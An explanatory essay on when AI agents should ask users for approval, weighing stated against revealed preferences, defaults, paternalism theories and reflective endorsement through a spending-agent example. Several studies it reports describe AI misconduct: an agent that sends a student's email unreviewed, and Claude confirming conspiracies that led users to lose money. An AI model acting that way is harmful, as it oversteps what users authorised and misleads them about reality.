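Only 5% of the students would have preferred a world without map apps, so they didn't simply dislike technology. But the size of the trap depends on how researchers measure it. Based on the payments, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off without it on their campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Students may also feel more social pressure than older people do.

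Competition at work could create a similar trap for delegation to AI. Suppose two analysts are competing for a bonus, and each can either check the agent's reports or send them out unread. If both check, each gets a benefit worth 3, counting both the bonus and the quality of the work. If only one checks, she falls behind and gets 1, while her faster colleague gets 4. If neither checks, they are level again, but the reports are worse and each gets 2. Each analyst gains by not checking, whatever her colleague does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A log would record both analysts delegating everything, yet both could say in a survey, without being confused or dishonest, that they would welcome an office rule requiring checks.

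No experiment seems to have measured this trap among workers. The closest evidence comes from parents. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child's education. When the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%, the average amount rose by more than 60%.

Some parents read about a trial in which students who had studied with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a reasoning test taken without it. This made parents more pessimistic about AI's effects and raised the share who would prefer that no student used it from 44% to 57%, but barely changed what they would pay. In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI didn't significantly improve parents' opinion of it or reduce their support for a ban. This makes it less likely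 that the result arose because parents took other families' use as a sign that the product was good.

The parents were buying access for a child, so the result doesn't show how workers decide whether to check an agent. A survey by the software company Adaptavist found that 38% of 2,500 office workers would remove generative AI altogether (Salivio, 2026, *Many workers would remove generative AI, survey finds*). That is consistent with a trap, but it doesn't show how many would give up AI if their colleagues kept it.

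Social pressure can also make people delegate too little. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with help from AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less, and did worse, when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on AI. They feared that relying on it heavily would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

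Groups may lose out when people choose to keep control. In the negotiation game in *Choose Your Agent*, players who let an AI negotiate for them gained an average of 0.201, while opponents without AI help gained 0.218. Delegating helped the other side, so players who kept control made the group poorer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a game in which players had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when they delegated to agents, yet most participants said afterwards they would prefer to play themselves, perhaps because the gains were so unequal.

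Researchers could test whether employees are in a trap by asking them two questions. How much would you need to be paid to check all of your agent's work while your colleagues carried on as before? And how much would you pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to check all of their agents' work? Employees are in a trap if they would need to be paid in the first case but would pay in the second. Their behaviour then shows what is best for each of them under the current rules, but their stated preference is the better guide to which rules they want.

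A rule helps only if enough people follow it. The Becker Friedman Institute reports in *Why Bans Fail* (2026) that about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with the country's social media ban. About two-thirds would have had to comply for young teenagers to think complying was worthwhile.

### No real alternative, or a setting nobody examined

Some behaviour reflects no preference between the options. A user may never have opened the settings page, or her employer may have chosen the settings for her. She may also want something the product doesn't offer. If the only choices are a prompt for every command and no checks, a user who wants three well-chosen prompts a day has to pick something she doesn't want.

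When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August 2026, users who had pinned a setting kept it, while those who had never set one got a notice and started new sessions in auto mode. A user in the second group might have approved every action by hand in July and none in September, even though her wishes hadn't changed. Employers can also change behaviour this way. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so their logs partly reflect a single management decision.

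However, Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Those users made an active choice, though perhaps only to get rid of the prompt in front of them.

Fortune (2026) reports on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP. More than half of the workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. The tools' logs would not have recorded that work, so a company that studied only those logs would overestimate how willing its staff were to delegate.

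A developer can measure the effect of a default by assigning it at random. Suppose that half of new users start with prompts and half with auto mode, and that after a month 90% of each group still have the setting they started with. Roughly 10% of users then choose auto mode regardless of the default, 10% choose prompts regardless, and 80% keep whichever setting they were given. The behaviour of that 80% is no reason to prefer either default. To learn what those users want, the developer has to make them choose without a default. Until then, the only evidence of what most users want is what they say, which may be weak evidence.

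### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can affect one person at once. A programmer might rightly trust her agent with routine commands, stop reading by mid-afternoon, and skip the last check before a release because her colleagues do. So a developer needs to estimate how much each cause contributes for each type of action.

| Cause | Test and telltale result | Which preference to trust |
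|---|---|---|
| Different questions or stakes | Ask people about the actions in their own logs. The gap disappears. | Both, each for the tasks it concerns |
| Approval fatigue | Vary the number of prompts before a harmless planted command. People catch fewer after many prompts and more after a break. | The stated wish for protection, though not as a request for more prompts |
| Learning | Question people again after months of use. Their answers have moved towards their behaviour, and they check more after seeing an error. | Experienced users' behaviour, where mistakes are easy to see |
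| Self-control | Offer a setting that users can't undo for a week. They choose it. | The choice made in advance |
| Collective trap | Compare the price of changing alone with the price of everyone changing. People need payment for the first and would pay for the second. | Stated preference for shared rules; behaviour for what suits one person under the present rules |
| No alternative, or an unexamined default | Assign the starting setting at random. Most people keep whichever they get. | Neither behaviour pattern; stated preference provisionally, until people make an active choice |

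## When it is justified to override what people choose

A developer who understands why a user made a choice still has to decide whether to override it. Suppose an agent buys groceries, train tickets and office supplies with a user's bank card, and asks her permission before each purchase. After two weeks, she switches off every permission prompt. The developer could accept her choice, warn her, make her confirm that she understands the risk, switch the prompts back on each month unless she renews her choice, or refuse to let her switch them off. Writers on paternalism disagree about how much anyone may restrict her choice for her own good.

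### What makes an interference paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes that one person acts paternalistically towards another if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because he believes the interference will be good for her.

A developer that won't let the user switch off the prompts acts without her consent, but whether it acts for her good depends on its reasons. A developer that refunds mistaken purchases, for example, might insist on prompts to save itself money. That could be fair or unfair, but it isn't paternalism.

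It is harder to say whether the developer interferes with the user's liberty. Dworkin describes a father who doubts his daughter's judgement about money and leaves her share to a sibling to spend in her interests. She had no legal claim to the money, so he doesn't seem to have interfered with her liberty. A developer that has never offered an off switch is in a similar position, because users have no claim to a particular feature and can choose another product. The interference is plainer if the developer removes a switch that people already use, and plainest if a law forbids all developers from offering one.

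### Mill's harm principle

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against overriding people's choices in *On Liberty* (1859). He holds that society may use legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion against adults only to stop them from harming others. Their own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason with them, persuade them or plead with them, but may not compel them or punish them for going ahead.

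On this view, the developer may warn the user as bluntly as it likes but must let her switch the prompts off. Claude Code comes close to this. Its command-line option for turning off all prompts is called "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic considers the option unsafe in most situations but lets people use it.

Mill had two kinds of reason for his principle, and they protect the user to different degrees. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good. Dworkin argues that such utilitarian reasoning can't support a nearly absolute ban on interference. Some interferences may well do more good than harm. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable in its own right. Mill thought that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if someone else could design a better one.

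Even this second reason allows exceptions. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because that single choice would end their freedom to make others. Wasting $25 doesn't reduce the user's freedom, but a purchase that emptied her account just before the rent was due could lead to her losing her home, and many later choices with it. Mill's exception might therefore support a limit on the agent's largest purchases, though not a prompt for every grocery purchase.

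### Whether the choice was informed and voluntary

The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted most of Mill's view but asked whether a harmful choice is really the person's own. He began with Mill's example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the person, an official may seize him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he may cross if he still wants to.

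In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg gives the example of a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is harmless, refusing it protects him from his own ignorance. If he says he wants to be harmed, the request is so strange that the state may stop him while someone finds out whether he is in his right mind. But if he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, the state should not forbid him the drug, unless the danger is so extreme that it casts doubt on his state of mind.

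Feinberg came to call protecting people from uninformed or involuntary choices *soft paternalism*. He opposed *hard paternalism*, which overrides informed and voluntary choices.

The user with the spending agent could be like the first patient or the last. She may believe that her bank will refund anything the agent buys by mistake, when it won't. A soft paternalist would let the developer delay the change until she knows who pays. But if she says that she expects to lose about $50 a year and that the peace and quiet is worth more to her, a soft paternalist has no reason to stop her. The developer can't tell which user she is from her click on the switch, and would learn more by asking a short question, such as "Who pays if the agent orders the wrong thing?", than by showing a warning that she can dismiss unread.

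The user doesn't need to understand everything. Arneson writes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg thought a choice only had to be "voluntary enough", and that he required more voluntariness for larger and less reversible harms. If an agent can spend $100 a month on things the user can return, one correct answer to a question checking her understanding might be enough. If the agent can transfer her life savings, the developer could reasonably ask her to wait a day and confirm again.

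Later regret doesn't make a choice involuntary. Arneson gives the example of young people who start smoking to suit their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, their choice is still voluntary because it reflects what they value now. Similarly, a user's later complaint about a bad purchase doesn't show that the developer should have overruled her.

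Feinberg also lists what determines whether a risk is reasonable: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to get what she wants, how much she values it, and whether she could get it more safely. An outsider can estimate all of these except how much she values the goal. The last factor counts against many existing products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of five commercial agents, finds that they tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control those guardrails. If a user must choose between forty prompts a day and none, switching them off is more reasonable than it would be if she could set a $50 spending limit, and a developer that doesn't offer such a limit has little basis for calling her reckless.

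Her choice does seem unusual. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 Americans from outside the software industry set a rule for an agent's spending before supervising it through a simulated day. Thirty-one chose to be asked, so at most four let the agent spend freely. Feinberg would presume that a choice is involuntary if it is clearly self-damaging and most calm people would not make it, though the person could prove otherwise. Letting software buy the groceries isn't self-damaging, even if it is unusual, so his presumption would not apply.

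Feinberg's critics think he protects people too little. Arneson argues that no right is so strong that it outweighs every possible loss. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts interferes with them far less than a theocracy that dictates how they live, so it needs much less justification. Confirming a payment that would empty her savings takes a user ten seconds and could prevent a disaster. Arneson's argument supports requiring that confirmation even if she fully understands the risk and objects.

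### Steering people without forbidding anything

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein want to help people by using *nudges*. They define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Their best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front. The manager has to put something there, so Thaler and Sunstein think it may as well be the healthy food.

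An agent's prompts also have to start either on or off, so the developer must pick a setting for users who haven't yet chosen one. But the user in the example has rejected that setting, and the developer's need to pick one is no reason to reverse her decision.

The developer could still nudge her by sending her a monthly list of what the agent bought, or by letting her setting lapse after a month unless she renewed it with one click. If renewing took six screens a day, it would no longer be a nudge, because the developer would be penalising her choice.

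A lapse of this kind works partly because people forget to renew, so one objection is that it exploits a weakness instead of giving them a reason. The developer could at least explain what it is doing and why. Explaining a nudge need not make it useless. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when researchers explained why they had chosen it.

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves", which in effect means as judged by people's idealised preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that such preferences always exist. In an experiment they describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned one wanted $7.12 to sell it. Owning a mug is a poor reason to value it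 at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which figure is wrong.

They then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and give him perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. But he may not be able to work out by reasoning how to weigh health against enjoyment, and then he could keep taking whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning.

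The spending user may be like Joe. Even with full knowledge of the agent's mistakes, she might be content with whichever setting she had, prompts on or off. In that case, she would have no "true" preference for a developer to appeal to when overriding her choice.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. The spending agent could produce a similar case if switching off the prompts also switched off a free check for duplicate orders that never interrupted her. Without the check, she would lose money and gain nothing. The developer could safely assume that she wanted to keep the check, but not that she wanted to keep the prompts, which took her time and attention.

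Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that economists can correct people's preferences without supposing that everyone has a perfectly rational agent inside. He appeals to structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. For example, a user may say that she can't afford to lose more than $100 a month, yet leave her AI agent free to spend $2,000. The developer can point out the conflict, but the user could resolve it either by lowering the limit or by accepting a larger risk, and the conflict doesn't show which she should do.

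### Forcing people for the sake of their own goals

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly defends laws that remove some options. She thinks nudges are worse, because they manipulate people and still leave them free to ruin themselves. If someone is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, she would pull his arm away even if he refused to believe her. She argues that many ordinary choices, such as smoking, are essentially the same, because people make errors of reasoning that defeat their own goals, and information often fails to correct those errors.

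She also rejects Feinberg's line between informed and uninformed choices. Many motorcyclists who ride without helmets only "sort of know" that it is dangerous, because they have never vividly imagined life after a serious injury. The spending user may likewise be able to explain that a fake shop could trick her agent without really expecting it to happen to her. Conly concludes that no natural boundary separates acceptable from unacceptable paternalism, and that an interference is justified if it does people more good than harm, counting the psychological burden.

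Her test requires an estimate. Suppose the agent makes 40 purchases a month, one in 200 is wrong, and a wrong purchase costs $60. The user can expect to lose $12 a month. Reading 40 prompts at 15 seconds each takes ten minutes a month, which costs the user $5 if their time is worth $30 an hour.

The result then depends on how many mistakes she would catch. In Yan's study, a separate group of 34 people had to approve every action. About two-thirds of the time, they rejected two purchases that nobody had asked for, $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. At that rate, required prompts would save the spending user $8 a month and leave her $3 better off. But the professional testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the prompts would save her about $1.60 and leave her $3.40 worse off. Yan's participants supervised only 18 actions, with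 no real money at stake, so a user who faces prompts for months may catch fewer mistakes.

Conly's argument therefore doesn't support compulsory prompts unless people read them. A spending cap might pass her test more easily because it works even when the user isn't paying attention.

### What planners know and what they want

Sunstein himself thinks Conly goes too far. In a review that The Dish excerpts in *The Nanny State's #1 Fan* (2013), he objects that coercion is blunt and people's tastes and situations differ. Someone may eat a lot because he enjoys food, not because he lacks willpower. In the calculation above, a user whose time is worth $60 an hour would lose $2 a month from compulsory prompts even if she caught two-thirds of the mistakes. A user close to her overdraft limit might gain far more than $3, because one wrong purchase could trigger several bank charges. The developer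 usually can't tell which kind of user it has.

Conly wants to serve people's own goals, but this user's goals of keeping her money and avoiding interruptions conflict. Anyone who makes her accept prompts has also decided how much each goal should count.

Developers also have their own interests. A company that takes a commission on purchases gains when users switch the prompts off, while one that pays for refunds gains when users keep them on. Either company could sincerely describe its policy as good for the user. Anthropic says that auto mode is safer than the average user's review. It also says that auto mode makes models built for long tasks more practical to leave running, and that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more code changes. These benefits give outsiders a reason to check the safety claim, though they don't make it false.

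Feinberg feared that a state with the power to overrule people's convictions about risk would inevitably misuse it. Conly answers that any law can be misused, and that an elected government can make good paternalistic laws if it is careful. Her answer is less reassuring when a company does the overruling, because users can't vote out its managers.

People may also benefit from making their own mistakes. Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, warns that adults who are treated as children will come to be like children, and he is sympathetic to a reading of Mill that gives people a right to be wrong. Conly replies that leaving people to suffer for their errors can be inhumane. Both arguments apply to the spending agent. A user who loses $25 on a lounge pass may learn to set a limit, but a user who loses her savings learns this too late to protect them.

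People can learn from small mistakes only if they notice them. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care whether they can undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what happened. A purchase log and a simple way to return goods would let the user take risks and learn from them without the developer deciding for her.

### Taking approvals away from someone who wants them

Suppose a different user has asked to approve every purchase, but the developer removes her approval prompts because an automatic check catches more mistakes. This meets all three of Dworkin's conditions as fully as forcing prompts on someone who doesn't want them. The developer interferes with her control over her own money, without her consent, because it believes she will be better off.

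The evidence for such checks is strong. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study. It stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier's protection, but removing them would not have stopped any more commands. The classifier's success is therefore a good reason to give the user an automatic check, but not to take away her prompts.

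Removing the prompts would save her time, but how she spends it is up to her, and she has said she wants the prompts. They also let her decide whether she wants a lounge pass, which the check can't decide for her even though it might recognise a fraudulent shop.

When Yan's agent tried to buy the insurance and the lounge pass, participants who had chosen to be asked about spending approved each purchase 61% of the time, compared with about a third among those who had to approve everything. A developer might argue from this that people who ask for prompts don't use them well. The comparison is loose, because the groups used different systems and Yan recruited some of the first group later. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass once they saw it. Yan distinguishes between a preference and a commitment: people who choose "ask" haven't decided anything in advance and remain free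 to decide each time, including to approve the purchase.

Anthropic didn't go as far as the developer in this example. It changed the default, but users could keep or restore manual approval, so this was closer to a nudge. Auto mode does override some choices in favor of caution. It ignores users' broadest permission rules and is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside site. The interference is small because users can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

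### When other people bear the loss

So far the user has risked only her own money. Suppose her agent books tables at five restaurants for the same evening and cancels four an hour beforehand. This harms the restaurants, which lose customers, but not her. Mill's principle allows interference here, and the interference isn't paternalistic because it is meant to protect the restaurants. We can no longer decide whether to override her choice just by asking whether she made it freely and how much she values peace and quiet.

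Her stated preference doesn't settle the question either, because she might insist on approving every booking herself and then approve all five without reading them. The restaurants need a rule that prevents the cancellations, such as letting the agent hold only one table at a time. If an automatic check protects them and her approval prompts don't, the developer may require the check even if she would rather rely on the prompts. She can keep the prompts as well.

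However, if her husband shares the account and has never heard of the agent, she can't accept the risk to his share of the money for him. He accepts that risk himself if he agrees to let the agent spend from the account. Similarly, an employee who uses a company card can't accept the risk for her employer, which is entitled to decide how much of its money an agent may spend without asking.

A developer could abuse this argument by finding some third party whom each choice affects. For example, her wasted $25 might make her slightly less generous to her friends. Feinberg saw this danger and assumed that some conduct affects other people only remotely and trivially. Without that assumption, anyone could defend any restriction as protection for somebody else. One safeguard is to leave out the user's own losses and see whether the restriction is still worthwhile. The one-table rule would pass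 this test, but compulsory prompts for her groceries would not.

People sometimes want a rule that restricts everyone, including themselves, because none of them can solve a shared problem alone. For example, if agents that stop to ask their users lose concert tickets to agents that don't, all the buyers might want a rule that makes every agent ask. Feinberg describes the same problem among competing companies and sees accepting a restriction that binds everyone as the only solution. Such a rule isn't paternalistic toward buyers who want it, but imposing it on any who don't still needs a justification.

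### What each argument requires in the spending case

Each argument depends on facts about the user, the agent and the people it affects.

| Argument | When it succeeds | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Mill: leave her alone | She is an adult who knows the risk, and only her own money is at stake. | Warn and persuade her, then leave the prompts off. |
| Feinberg: make sure that the choice is hers | She misunderstands what the agent can spend or who pays, or nobody has found out whether she does. | Delay the change until she understands, with more care for larger and less reversible losses. |
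| Thaler and Sunstein: steer her | She hasn't chosen yet, or can undo the steering with a click, and the developer is open about it. | Pick the starting setting, send reminders, let her choice lapse unless she renews it. |
| Infante and colleagues: no "true" preference | The dispute is about how much quiet is worth, and not about a clear mistake. | Nothing in the name of her "true" preference. |
| Conly: force her | Users like her reliably defeat their own goals, milder measures fail, and the restriction saves them more than it costs. | Require approvals or a spending cap. |
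| Arneson: no right is absolute | The loss would be ruinous and the interference is slight. | Require one confirmation for the largest payments, even if she understands and objects. |
| Protecting others | Mistakes fall on people who haven't accepted the risk, and the safeguard really reduces them. | Require the safeguard, whatever she prefers. |

If the user spends her own money, understands the refund rules and has limited the agent to $100 a month, there is a strong case for leaving the prompts off. Only Conly's argument could justify forcing them on her, and only if she would read them. If she gives the agent access to her savings, the developer has good reason to make her confirm the largest payments. Likewise, if a user wants to approve everything, the developer may add a check and tell her how much better it performs, but should let her keep the prompts.

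## Using what people would endorse on reflection

A user may say in a survey that her agent should ask before every payment, then change her mind after a week of prompts. Or she may switch the prompts off and regret it when she reads her bank statement. In both cases she would revise her choice once she knew more, so neither her stated nor her revealed preference is a safe guide. A third option is reflective endorsement, which means giving the agent as much freedom as she would approve of after informed, unhurried thought. Most users never do that thinking, so the developer has to estimate what they would conclude.

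### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt published an influential account of this kind of approval in 1971. He wrote that people "may also want to have (or not to have) certain desires" (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*), and he called these wants second-order desires. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to determine what he does. When the addict takes the drug, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a *wanton*, who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

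Three programmers might each approve two hundred commands a day without reading them. The first is happy to be someone who doesn't read them, the second is annoyed with herself every evening, and the third has never thought about it. Their logs are identical, but only the first endorses her habit. Frankfurt's account also gives a reason to let the deliberate self speak for the user, which the two-selves model took for granted. The annoyed programmer's deliberate self should speak for her because she sides with it.

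But second-order desires can be shallow or adopted from others. The annoyed programmer may have picked up her guilt from a compulsory security course, and might lose it if she thought about how little her reading achieves. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt's work, raises the possibility that a desire is truly ours because of its role in our lives, even if we never freely adopted it.

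The happy programmer could also be mistaken about the facts. She may think her agent works on a test machine when it has access to the company's customer records. To deal with cases like hers, philosophers revised the account to require that the person be informed.

### What a better-informed self would advise

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton defined a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning.

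Railton's wording matters for AI agents because what a fully informed person would want for herself can differ from what she would advise her actual self to want. A programmer who knew everything would know in advance which of today's commands was harmful, so she would tell the agent to skip it and would have no use for confirmation prompts. She might still advise her actual self, who doesn't know which command is harmful, to keep a prompt for deletions. A developer who asked only what an expert user would want for herself could therefore remove protection that ordinary users need.

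### Reliance in Claude's constitution

In the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and colleagues use a less demanding version of the standard. They write that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection", which covers someone who wants code but not a coding lesson. This changes if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. For instance, they want Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

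Under this standard, how much reliance on an agent is acceptable depends on what the person wants. Suppose two people let an agent write and send all their messages in Spanish. One imports wine and wants the right bottles to arrive on time. He does not want to learn Spanish, he checks the invoices, and he would be happy with the arrangement however long he thought about it. The other has just moved to Madrid and hopes to make friends there. After a year she can't talk to the neighbours she has been writing to, and if she had foreseen this, she would have asked the agent to correct her own attempts instead. Both approved every message, but they wanted different things from the messages, and an agent could find that out by asking.

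Askell and colleagues also tell Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. So under the constitution, Claude shouldn't turn every translation request into a language lesson.

### What users approve of at the time

Researchers can't observe what a person would think after ideal reflection, but they can compare what people approve of at the time with how they feel after acting. The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

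The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill isn't enough by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered by this definition. A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation is the kind that could have one of these effects. Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, published the rates of severe cases.

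| Type of potential | What could happen | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false. | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | The user adopts moral judgments that aren't her own. | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user acts against her own values. | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life. | 1 in 6,000 |

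Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion potential.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Programmers' satisfaction with coding agents is therefore a poor guide to how people would feel about an agent that writes to their families.

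A smaller Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude rated the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because it counts as agreement when a human rates a conversation mild and Claude rates it moderate.

To find out whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues rated another sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. In most of them, Claude hadn't steered the user. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted Claude's answers.

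The pattern changed in conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had acted against their own values on Claude's words, or had adopted value judgments that weren't theirs, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

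This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation will rate it badly. The high ratings are also hard to interpret. People who leave a thumbs up or down are not typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. A person might think carefully and still want Claude to write her difficult messages.

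They also tested whether training on human preferences would discourage disempowering replies. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. The researchers generated 3,600 conversations that might elicit disempowering replies and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. They drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best from increasingly large sets of them. This imitates increasingly strong training. The share of disempowering replies among the picks barely changed as the sets grew. It should have fallen if the model scored these replies lower than others, and risen if it favoured them as strongly as users' ratings did. The grading was noisy and the conversations were artificial, but a developer who trains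 an agent on approvals shouldn't assume that this will produce the kind of reliance people would endorse.

### Mistakes that nobody regrets

The exception to the drop in ratings was users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. They still gave more thumbs-up than average. Some had ended relationships or lost money over a conspiracy that Claude had told them was real, and most of them still believed in it, so they saw nothing to regret.

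Regret therefore has the same weakness as complaints about code, because it misses mistakes that people don't discover. Suppose two agents each make 100 harmful mistakes. One books flights for the wrong day, and its users discover 90 of the mistakes. The other pays slightly too much for insurance, and its users discover 10. If everyone who discovers a mistake regrets delegating the task, the flight agent causes 90 regrets and the insurance agent 10.

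Judging an agent by a user's regret can also be unfair. The user may wish she hadn't let the agent book a train that the railway later cancelled, even though she would have picked the same train herself.

A developer can get closer to informed reflection by giving people the facts before asking what they think. With users' permission, it could pay someone to check a random sample of an agent's completed actions. It would then tell each user what the checker found, including which actions went well, and ask her the next day whether she would let the agent do the same again. This would reveal that an agent had bought overpriced insurance. It would work less well for a message to the user's sister, because a checker can spot a wrong date but only the user can tell whether the message sounded like her.

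### Regretting something that went well

People can also object to an action that an agent performed competently. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. One task was to email a professor, and the agent wrote and sent the email without showing it to the student first.

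After each task, the students rated it on scales from 1 to 5. Their wish to be asked first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, in which users accept that the agent did its work well but regret that it acted without their authorisation.

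One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but he still thought that something should have stopped it until a person had reviewed the text. He explained that he might have wanted to add or leave out some context. His instruction conflicted with his considered view, so by following it exactly, the agent did something that, a few minutes later, he didn't endorse.

Several features of the study probably made the regret look stronger than it would be in daily life. The students gave the email the lowest score for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for everything else, so some of their unhappiness may have been about its quality. The researchers also asked them to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which encouraged worries they might not have raised themselves. And each student saw only one email, so none had to decide whether to keep previewing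 emails after dozens of them.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone aren't enough. They had also classed checking an assignment before submission as high-stakes, yet that task produced the least demand for approval. In that task, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't show which difference mattered. It is safer to conclude that these students were content to let an agent prepare things but wanted a say before it committed them to something in front of another person.

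### Whether full information makes sense

Philosophers began attacking the idea of a fully informed self soon after Brandt and Railton proposed it. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can be presented in many ways and that a person's desires may depend on the presentation. Suppose a developer could tell a user that an AI agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, or show her a film of a man whose rent payment failed because of such a mistake. Both would be accurate. If she would let the agent pay her bills after reading the number but not after watching the film, there is no single answer to what she would want if she were informed.

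David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that one person could take in all the relevant information. To compare two ways of living, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, but having some experiences makes others impossible. For example, someone who has studied every failure of every AI agent can no longer feel the ease of a person who never thinks about them. Rosati added that complete information might change someone so much that her actual self would have no reason to accept her informed self's advice.

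One reply is that these criticisms apply to a definition of what is good for a person, whereas a developer needs only a rough method for finding it. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws this distinction but concedes that some of the criticisms may also apply to the method.

The objections apply most strongly to big questions about how to live. Whether an agent should ask before paying a new supplier is a smaller question, and a user needs only a few minutes to learn the error rate, the refund rules and how long each prompt takes. Velleman's problem remains, but the developer can test for it by presenting the same facts in two or three fair ways. If most users give the same answer each time, the developer can rely on that answer. If their answers depend on the presentation, the developer should offer them a choice.

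### Whose values the developer is describing

People easily attribute their own values to someone else's better judgment. A designer who loves writing may feel sure that users would, on reflection, want to write their own wedding speeches. An executive whose company earns more when agents run longer may feel equally sure that users would, on reflection, want fewer interruptions. Nothing users say or do can refute either claim, because the designer and the executive can each answer that the users haven't reflected enough.

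Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgments for the user's "risks disempowering them", however good its intentions. Their own measurements raise a similar concern, because Claude rates conversations for action distortion without consulting the user. Human raters may well agree with Claude's rating, but a user whose love letters were judged this way might be perfectly happy with them.

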